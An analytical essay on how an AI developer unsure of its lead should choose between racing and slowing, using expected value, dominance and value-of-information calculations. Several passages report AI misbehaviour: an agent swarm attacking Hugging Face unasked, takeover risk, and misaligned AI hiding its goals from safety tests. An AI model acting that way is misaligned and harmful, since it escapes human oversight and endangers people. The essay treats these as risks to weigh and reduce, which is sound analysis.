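# How an AI leader unsure of its lead should choose between racing and slowing: expected value, maximin, minimax regret and robust planning

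## The choice facing an AI leader who does not know how far ahead it is

Companies and countries compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the leader is the one whose AI is most advanced. The leader can race, developing at full speed and doing only the safety work that causes no delay. Or it can slow, by pausing or keeping to a lower pace, and use the time to make its systems safer. How long it can slow before a rival catches up depends on its lead, which is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The leader must choose without knowing how long its lead is. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, and they do not all favor the same option.

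Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the hopeful version of the choice in an interview with ChinaTalk, recorded after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. If the United States is two years ahead of China, it might spend six months making sure that what it builds is safe and still be ahead. With a lead of only four months, the same pause would leave it two months behind.

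The leader faces two main risks, being overtaken and loss of control. It is overtaken if it slows for longer than its lead and a rival reaches decisive capability first. Loss of control means that AI systems escape human direction, with catastrophic and irreversible results, whoever built them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes the American version of the problem as weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing the lead.

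### What slowing could buy

The case for slowing assumes that time helps with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that it does now, though it did not in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have revealed little about dangerous systems. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His worry about full speed comes partly from a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet. These are one executive's judgements, and he does not quantify the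 reduction in risk.

The leader may also have less than a year or two. Greenblatt (2025) sorts safety plans by the time available in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. With strong international cooperation, there might be ten years. A US government that secured a lead to make time for safety work might have one to three. A leading company on its own would have two to nine months and would aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AI systems.

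Leaders sometimes slow on this smaller scale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (the first large stage of building it) by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right about the gaps, a few such delays would use up a company's lead.

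The size of a lead depends on how it is measured. Parrack puts the American lead over China at a few months in research and development but several years in computing power, and adds that a rival could suddenly close much of the gap by stealing the leader's models.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The leader does not know the odds it faces, and economists have long distinguished such problems from those in which the odds are known. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that the weather was only moderately so. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, as was the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. He saw no scientific basis for calculating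 any probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." He also observed that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had added up every advantage and disadvantage, each multiplied by its probability.

An AI leader's uncertainty about its lead looks much more like Keynes's example of war than his example of roulette. Rivals keep their progress secret, and there is no record of earlier races to advanced AI that would show how often the runner-up was closer than it seemed. The hazard, meaning the chance that development at full speed ends in loss of control, is uncertain in the same way.

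This condition is now called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The AI race arguably qualifies on all three counts. People disagree about whether a lead comes from research or computing power, how likely disaster is, and how bad it would be for a rival to win.

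*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the decision maker can list the possible situations but puts no probabilities on them. This leaves out situations nobody has thought of, which is a real limitation, but it makes the problem small enough to write down.

### The four-state example

A description of the leader's decision needs options, states and payoffs. The options are what the leader can do, here racing or slowing. A state is one complete way the unknown facts might be, and it does not depend on what the leader chooses. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is if the leader takes a given option in a given state.

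The clause about independence matters because the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects for this reason to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. The example below holds fixed whether development at full speed *would* be fatal, but whether anyone dies still depends on what the leader, and then the rival, does.

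A safe win by the leader scores 100 and loss of control scores 0. The leader is considering a single slowdown of fixed length. A lead counts as long if it exceeds that length and short otherwise, so a six-month lead is long for a leader considering a three-month slowdown and short for one considering a year-long slowdown. The two unknowns each have two possible values, which gives four states.

| State | Lead | Full speed is | Race | Slow |
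|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Safe | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | Long | Fatal | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | Short | Safe | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | Short | Fatal | 0 | 0 |

In the racing column, the payoff depends only on whether full speed is safe, because a leader that races stays in front whether its lead is long or short. Not knowing the length of its lead therefore hurts a leader only if it slows.

**Slowing with a long lead** scores 90. The leader still wins, but it loses 10 points because the benefits of AI arrive later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years afterwards. Parrack suggests, however, that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If so, the score should be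 closer to 100.

In state 2, the same 90 also rests on the generous assumption that the slowdown works. Amodei claims only that extra time would reduce the danger. If the safety work succeeded half the time, slowing in state 2 would be worth 45 on average.

**Slowing with a short lead when full speed is safe (30).** The rival overtakes, and nothing goes wrong with its AI. People are alive and still have some prospect of the cures, but the rival has the upper hand. This is the most disputed number in the table. In its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic insists that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. A leader that believes this will score a rival's win low, perhaps below 30. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks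 how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else also count. A leader persuaded by this argument would score a rival's win much higher.

**Slowing with a short lead when full speed is fatal (0).** The rival overtakes at full speed and loses control of its AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that if the two countries are evenly matched, the United States has to worry both about China building unsafe AI and about being dominated by China, which he called "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". The entry is 0 on the assumption that the danger lies in the technology and is the same for everyone, and that the rival neither slows once it is ahead nor learns from the leader's safety work. The last part may be too pessimistic, since Amodei said in the same interview that he would be happy to have DeepSeek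 copy Anthropic's methods. If copying helped, the entry would be above 0.

Numbers like these are easier to judge as bets. If 30 means what it appears to mean, the leader is indifferent between a rival's safe win and a gamble with a 30% chance of its own safe win and a 70% chance of permanently losing control of AI. That is an extreme view of a world in which nobody has lost control of anything. The 90 is also more extreme than it looks, because it implies that the leader would accept a 10% chance of irreversible catastrophe to avoid the delay. Both numbers bias the comparison towards racing, while the assumption that a slowdown always works biases it towards slowing.

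The payoffs are the leader's own valuations, so research on AI could not correct them. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory takes the decision maker's preferences as given, even when other people find them unethical. A citizen of the rival country might put 100 where the leader puts 30. The theory does require somebody to commit to magnitudes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, illustrates this with a doctor who can either keep a patient at risk of illness under surveillance or treat the patient aggressively. Aggressive treatment prevents more disease but causes more side effects. Agreeing on that does not settle which option to choose, because the answer depends on how large each effect is.

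### Why the table does not settle the matter

Before applying any contested decision rule, the leader should check whether one option never does worse than another and sometimes does better. Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the payoff of option *c* in state *s*. Dominitz and Manski say that option *d* weakly dominates option *c* if *w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) in every state and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) in at least one. Almost every researcher in the field agrees that a decision maker should throw out dominated options.

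Neither option in the table can be eliminated this way. Racing does better in state 1 (100 against 90) and state 3 (100 against 30), slowing does better in state 2 (90 against 0), and they tie in state 4. Neither could be eliminated even if the disputed 30 were any other number from 0 to 100, because racing would still do better in state 1 and slowing in state 2.

Certainty about the danger or the lead can make one option dominate the other. If the leader is certain that full speed is safe, only states 1 and 3 remain, and racing dominates. If it is certain that full speed is fatal, only states 2 and 4 remain, and slowing weakly dominates because the two options tie in state 4. More surprisingly, if the leader is convinced that its lead is short, racing dominates however likely full speed is to be fatal. Only states 3 and 4 remain, and racing does better in state 3, while slowing cannot prevent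 the disaster in state 4. This reasoning underlies the familiar complaint that if America slows down, China will just jump ahead.

For a leader convinced that its lead is long, only States 1 and 2 remain. Each option is better in one of them, so the choice depends on the hazard. Amodei seems to be roughly in this position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that part of Amodei's answer to worries about China is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That answer supports the view that the United States can slow down safely, but the case for slowing also needs an argument that full speed is dangerous enough to justify the delay.

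People can therefore mistake convictions of this kind for arguments. Dominitz and Manski use the phrase "incredible certitude" for a strong belief with no credible foundation, and they warn that a decision maker who leaves out real possibilities will wrongly count some options as dominated. A leader makes this mistake if it rules out states 1 and 2 because a rival *might* be close. They also warn against the opposite mistake of ignoring credible information and treating everything as possible.

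Once the leader has listed all four states, it still needs a rule for choosing between its options, and there is no neutral way to pick one. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". Under the expected value rule, the leader estimates how probable each state is and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. Under maximin, it picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. Under minimax regret, it works out how far each option falls short of the best available payoff in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under robust decision-making, which RAND lists among its main methods for deep uncertainty, it looks for a plan that would do acceptably across a wide range of futures, and it can consider plans that it would revise as it learns.

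## What is known about the size of the lead

Each of these rules starts from what the leader knows, and the leader knows its lead only roughly. Most published estimates compare the United States with China, and in late 2026 many of them put the gap at six to nine months. But they measure the gap in different ways, and few address how it would change if the leader slowed down, which is what the leader most needs to know.

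### Estimates in months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These data end in December 2025.

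CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were held out, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions.

Later that month Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reported a gap half that size between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

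The four-month figure also depends on how scores are converted into time. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 index points. It estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points equal about seven months. Both figures can be right if the top score had recently been rising faster than its trend. But the difference matters to a leader planning a six-month pause, which would outlast a four-month lead but not a seven-month one.

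The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs from about 140 to 153, which is almost a year of progress at the usual rate. That interval is unusually wide, and the one for DeepSeek-V3.2 covers about five months. Epoch has since changed its method, and Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

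Other estimates from 2026 are similar. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, puts China 3 to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's Chinese version of the report, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the gap at six to nine months on 12 November. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

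This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these people are probably repeating one another. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood telling a hearing that China is "generally considered to be about seven months behind". Seven months is Epoch's average, and Mahmood was reporting the general view rather than a second measurement.

The leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores equals three or four months of progress at the usual rate. The uncertainty intervals around the three scores overlap, so the scores don't show which company was ahead.

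This fits Amodei's remark that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses alone for six months should expect an American competitor to pass it, whatever China does. In the four-state example, this is the case where the company is convinced its lead is short, and racing dominates. The estimates for China matter more to a government that can slow all its companies, or to companies that agree to slow together.

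### What test scores leave out

Some comparisons make the American lead look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October, "the lowest on record". These figures cannot all come from one series, because 3% in October would not be a record low if the same series had already shown 2.7% in April.

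A gap of a few percent in test scores is also a poor measure of a lead in time. If one model answers 97% of a test correctly and another answers 94%, their scores differ by about 3%, but the weaker model fails twice as often. Near the top of a test, large differences in ability show up as only a few points. Converting those points into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test have been rising.

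The reception of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how much an estimate of the lead can depend on the choice of test. American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

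A week after the announcement, government testers published very different findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in the software that powers Chrome, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

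The testers called these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Still, the gap in hacking was clearly larger than the gap in web design, and hacking seems much closer to a capability that could decide a race.

The measured size of the lead also depends on the date. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Any measure of this kind makes the lead look smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just before the next one.

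Outside testers are also limited to the models that developers let them use. A comparison of public models understates the American lead if an American company is keeping its strongest model to itself, and overstates it if a Chinese company is doing so. An outsider cannot tell how large either error is. The leader knows about its own unreleased models but not its rival's.

### Copying and theft

Part of China's measured capability may come from the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. This explanation is unproven but plausible,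 because the safeguards on public American models limit what a model trained on their outputs could learn about attacks.

A leader that slows down also gives its rival less to copy. This is the main point of *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), which argues that a leader should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. It separates China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own computing power, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers.

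If most Chinese progress is homegrown, it will continue at about the same speed while the United States pauses, so the United States can pause for roughly the length of today's gap before losing its lead. If most of it comes from the United States, Chinese progress will slow too, and the United States can pause for longer.

Distillation alone can bring a rival level with the model it copies, but not past it, so a rival that depends on distillation might catch a paused leader within weeks and then stall. The four-state example leaves out this possibility, because it treats a short lead as a lost race whenever the leader slows. Smuggled chips are more dangerous than distillation here, because a rival can use them to train a better model than any the leader has.

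Theft of a model's weights or of algorithmic secrets would make most of these estimates obsolete. Parrack calls a lead that China could take overnight "functionally illusory" and doubts that frontier companies are on track to secure themselves against a state. A leader that races can still have its weights stolen. Parrack counts the risk of theft in favor of pacing, which would give companies time to improve their security.

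### The advantage in computing power

Parrack's case for slowing relies on computing power for AI (compute), of which the United States has about nine times as much as China.

Estimates of the lead in compute agree more closely than estimates of the lead in months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States at 77% of total capacity and China at 12%, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1. Wang puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, put it at 10 to 1 and growing.

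Compute speeds up research because a company can run more experiments at once and, as AI improves, employ more AI researchers. Doubling the compute does not double the speed, since some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. These two numbers fit a simple rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute:

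speed ratio ≈ √3.5 ≈ 1.9

If this is right, the leader can slow down without losing any of its lead. A lab that can work 1.9 times as fast as its rival could cut its speed almost in half and still match the rival's pace. It would then need only as much research compute as the rival, or about 29% of its own (1 ÷ 3.5), and could put the rest into safety and security. Parrack also suggests using twice as much research compute as China, which under the square-root rule would make the leader about 1.4 times as fast and let its lead grow. The lab could even recover from a complete pause. At full speed it gains 0.9 months on its rival every month, so it could make up for a six-month pause in just under seven months.

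The historical record gives some reason for doubt. A lab working 1.9 times as fast as its rival for a year should add almost 11 months to its lead. But in Epoch's data, the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and never exceeded 14. AI may have been too weak in those years to turn compute into research at this rate, which would fit Parrack's view that the conversion improves as AI does. Or American labs may have been much faster, but copying cancelled the advantage. In that case, the compute lead will turn into a longer research lead only if the United States can stop the copying.

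Parrack also argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and military. The ratio could be even higher after setting aside compute for research. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and China and one American lab each use 0.5 units for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5. This gives Parrack's figure of 17 to 1. If four American labs each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

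This advantage would survive the theft of a model, because the thief would still need chips to run it. It would not help if whoever first reaches some decisive capability wins the race.

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail:

- **China might pool its compute when the United States cannot.** The ratio of 9 to 1 compares countries, but separate companies do the American research. Suppose one of them holds a fifth of American compute. Against a single Chinese project with all of China's, its advantage would be 1.8 to 1, and the square-root rule would make it only about 1.3 times as fast. A company with a ninth of American compute would have no advantage at all.

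- **Export controls might fail while the United States slows down.** The compute lead depends partly on policy, and in the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up after American policymakers leave loopholes open. The longer a slowdown lasts, the more time there is for this to happen. A count of chips on American soil can also mislead. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

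- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** With better chips and more of them, it could probably overtake China again, provided that nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime. The four-state example assumes that something has.

The compute argument therefore supports slowing down more strongly than it supports a complete pause. A leader that keeps working at its rival's speed, and has some way of monitoring the rival, can speed up again if the gap starts to close. If it stops for a year instead, it depends on its estimate of the gap being right at the start and staying right.

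### A probability, a range or a list of possible leads

Every estimate in months implies that the American lead over China is long enough for a six-week national slowdown. Only theft or hidden Chinese progress would make it too short. For a six-month slowdown, the estimates disagree. For a 15-month slowdown, they all imply that the lead is too short, and only the compute argument suggests otherwise.

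A single probability for that middle case would be hard to justify, even one based on how often the gap in Epoch's data was below six months. Those gaps come from public models, during years when the United States was racing and China could copy the results. They provide little evidence about a period in which the United States slows, and none about the chance that someone steals the weights. Experts have not converged on an answer either. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) discusses the gap with the head of Epoch's insights team and reports that both have "so much uncertainty" about where AI is heading.

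A bare list of possible leads would treat two weeks and three years the same as seven months, although years of measurements and two governments' tests favor seven months. The evidence supports a range of probabilities, and that range is wide for a six-month slowdown. A leader would struggle to defend either a 2% or a 98% chance that its lead over China is short. It would also struggle to show that the right number is 30% and not 50%, but it has to pick one number to use the expected value rule.

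## Expected value: how likely a short lead must be before racing pays

The expected value rule ranks the options by their probability-weighted average payoffs. With *p*(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, the expected value of option *c* is

EV(*c*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all the states. The probabilities are the leader's own degrees of belief, so it can apply the rule even when nobody has measured them. Dominitz and Manski call this approach Bayesian decision theory and describe it as perhaps the most widely discussed way of choosing under uncertainty.

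### Why anyone should maximize an average

An insurer has an obvious reason to rely on averages, because it takes the same kind of risk thousands of times. The race to advanced AI may happen only once, but the best-known argument for maximizing expected value does not depend on repetition. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from axioms, which are conditions on preferences that a reasonable person might accept. One is that the person can rank any two options, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they had given every state a probability and every outcome a score, and then picked the option with the highest expected score.

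The argument for using expected value relies heavily on an axiom called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options lead to the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Racing and slowing both score 0 in state 4. If they both scored 50 there instead, a leader that preferred slowing should still prefer it, because its choice makes no difference in that state. Most people find the principle reasonable when they hear it, though people who dislike unknown probabilities sometimes violate it.

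Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for probabilities in a different way, by showing how a bookmaker could exploit someone whose bets are inconsistent. Suppose a leader will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if its lead is long, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if its lead is short. It pays $1.20 for the pair and collects $1 whatever happens. But a leader can decline to bet. If it would pay at most 20 cents for the short-lead ticket, sell one for no less than 50 cents, and make no trade at prices in between, a bookmaker could not make a certain profit from it.

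Neither argument helps the leader decide which probabilities to use. The leader could satisfy Savage's axioms whether it put the chance of a short lead at 2% or 98%.

### The break-even probability

Let *q* be the probability that the lead is short and *h* the hazard, and assume for now that the two are independent. Racing scores 100 if full speed is safe and 0 otherwise:

EV(race) = 100(1 − *h*)

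Slowing scores 90 if the lead is long. If the lead is short, it scores 30, and only when full speed is safe:

EV(slow) = 90(1 − *q*) + 30*q*(1 − *h*)

Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives the break-even probability:

*q*(break-even) = (100*h* − 10) / (60 + 30*h*)

The leader should race if it thinks a short lead is more likely than this, and slow if less likely.

At a hazard of 10%, the break-even probability is 0, because slowing gains exactly as much by removing the danger as it loses through delay, which is 10 points. Any chance of a short lead then makes racing the better choice. The break-even probability rises to 0.15 at a hazard of 20% and 0.53 at 50%.

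A leader that sees a 20% chance of irreversible catastrophe should still race if it puts the chance of a short lead above 15%. With a long lead, slowing beats racing by 10 points on average (90 against 80), but with a short lead it does worse by 56 points (24 against 80). Slowing therefore has the higher expected value only if a long lead is more than 5.6 times as likely as a short one.

Much of that 56-point loss comes from the low score for a rival's safe win. If that score is *v* instead of 30, the formula becomes

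*q*(break-even) = (100*h* − 10) / (90 − *v*(1 − *h*))

| Value of a rival's safe win | Hazard 10% | Hazard 20% | Hazard 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. They could reach that position through correct arithmetic. A leader that scores a rival's win at 0 and sees a 30% chance of a short lead should race at any hazard up to 37%. If it scores the rival's win at 80, the limit falls to 17%. People disagree this much about the score. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay written from a fairly utilitarian perspective, argues that some common reasons for disliking the Chinese Communist Party matter less in the long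 term than they seem.

The assumption that the two unknowns are independent matters much less. With a hazard of 20% and a 30% chance of a short lead, slowing has an expected value between 66 and 72 points however the unknowns are related, and racing has an expected value of 80.

An essay in Lawfare also uses expected value but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that racing makes sense when the prize is huge and the downside is small, and that two countries at rough parity should call off the race. The conclusions differ because the essay gives the rivals a third option, cancelling the race together, while the leader in the four-state example can only act alone. The essay also brings in risk aversion, which the payoffs here already include if the leader set them by asking which gambles it would accept.

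### When slowing only reduces the danger

In the calculation so far, slowing with a long lead removes the danger completely. People who estimate the risk are rarely that optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% even in a case favorable to Anthropic, where the company has a three-month lead and uses it to build powerful AI more carefully. Greenblatt thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but doubts that anyone will have that long.

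Let *r* be the risk that remains after a slowdown that fits within the lead. Slowing with a long lead is then worth 90(1 − *r*), and the break-even probability is

*q*(break-even) = [90(1 − *r*) − 100(1 − *h*)] / [90(1 − *r*) − 30(1 − *h*)]

Greenblatt's 20% can serve as *r*. The nearest figure for the hazard at full speed is Greenblatt's overall estimate of about 40% for a takeover by misaligned AI, which is a rough stand-in because it presumably covers some futures in which developers slow down. With these two numbers, racing is worth 60 and slowing with a long lead is worth 72. The break-even probability of a short lead is 0.22, about half of what it would be if the slowdown removed all the danger.

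The US government can be fairly confident that its lead over China would survive a three-month slowdown. A single company has American competitors much closer behind, so its chance of being overtaken in three months is probably well above the 22% threshold. On these numbers, the government should slow and a company acting alone should race.

Some people expect even less from a short slowdown. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and calls misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome". If half of such slowdowns ended in takeover, slowing with a long lead would be worth only 45 and could beat racing only if the hazard at full speed were above 55%.

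Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the AI 2027 scenario, does put the danger about that high. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. He said a few extra months would probably not fix this, and even a decade-long slowdown agreed on and verified by the United States and China would leave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. No leader could slow down for a decade on its own, because a longer slowdown lowers *r* but makes it more likely that the lead runs out.

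How much a slowdown helps depends on how productive safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of that research removes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this productivity matters. It starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, then varies the productivity of safety research. The last column below combines Gan's risks with the payoffs of the four-state example.

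| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Break-even probability of a short lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 60% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 51% | 15% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 32% | 6% | 0.25 |

In the model, more productive safety research weakens the case for pausing. Labs do some safety research even while they race, so making that research more productive also makes racing safer and leaves less danger for a pause to remove.

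The AI Futures Project thinks that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If this means even odds that a 12-month pause outlasts the lead, slowing has the higher expected value in the baseline case, at about 31 points to 25 for racing. If safety research is twice as productive, racing has the higher expected value.

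### The value of finding out first

A leader that doesn't know whether its lead is short may be able to find out before it chooses. The value of information is how much finding out would raise its expected payoff. In the earlier example, a slowdown works perfectly, the hazard is 20% and the chance of a short lead is 30%. Racing is worth 80 and slowing is worth 70.2, so an uninformed leader races.

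Suppose it could first learn the length of its lead. It would find a long lead 70% of the time, slow down and score 90. The other 30% of the time it would race and score 80 on average:

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87

Learning the lead is therefore worth 7 points. Now suppose the leader could learn whether full speed is fatal. If it is safe, which has an 80% chance, the leader races and scores 100. If it is fatal, the leader slows and averages 63, because its lead may still turn out to be short:

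0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 63 = 92.6

Learning about the hazard is worth 12.6 points, nearly twice as much. Once a leader knows whether full speed is fatal, one option dominates the other, so learning how far behind China is would not change its decision.

That conclusion assumes a perfect test for danger, which may never exist. Kokotajlo worries about hidden failures, in which a misaligned AI understands its situation and conceals its goals until it no longer needs to. A test that never gives a false alarm but misses half of the real dangers is worth 6.3 points, slightly less than learning how long the lead is. If the leader has to pause to run the test, the pause also uses up some of the lead.

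Information has no value when it could not change the choice. At a hazard of 5%, a leader should race even if its lead is long, so it would gain nothing by measuring its lead.

Evidence about how well safety research works can be valuable too. Gan studies a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly danger and the total delay. If the regulator has to allow for the possibility that safety research is weak, one way of keeping both promises costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If it knows the research is as productive as the baseline scenario assumes, the cheapest plan of a similar kind costs them 4.1%.

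### Probabilities without evidence

At a hazard of 20%, a leader that puts the chance of a short lead at 10% should slow, and one that puts it at 20% should race. Evidence that separates those two estimates would be hard to find, so a leader that already wants to race can choose the higher one and present the result as a calculation. Dominitz and Manski make a similar complaint about researchers who assign probabilities to their assumptions about missing data, often with "little credible basis to choose a prior" (a starting set of probabilities).

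A leader with no reason to think one state more likely than another could use Laplace's rule, an apparently neutral option, and treat all four states as equally likely. Racing then has an expected value of 50 and slowing 52.5, so the leader should slow.

But the four states are only one way of dividing up the possibilities. A lead could be short because the rival has made fast progress of its own or because it has stolen the leader's model. If the leader lists these cases separately, it has six states, and four of them involve a short lead. Equal weights now put the chance of a short lead at two-thirds. Racing is still worth 50, but slowing is worth only 40, so the leader should now race even though nothing about the world has changed. Splitting the long lead in two instead would favor slowing. Equal weights are reasonable for the faces of a die because the faces are alike, but the states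 of an AI race have no such symmetry.

Extreme payoffs can also determine the choice. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the "astronomical loss" from deploying an unsafe system outweighs even enormous competitive gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries that respond to each other, likewise allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. Suppose the leader scores loss of control at −10,000 and keeps the other payoffs the same. At a hazard of 1%, it would previously have raced whatever its lead, but now it should race only if the chance of a short lead is above 57%.

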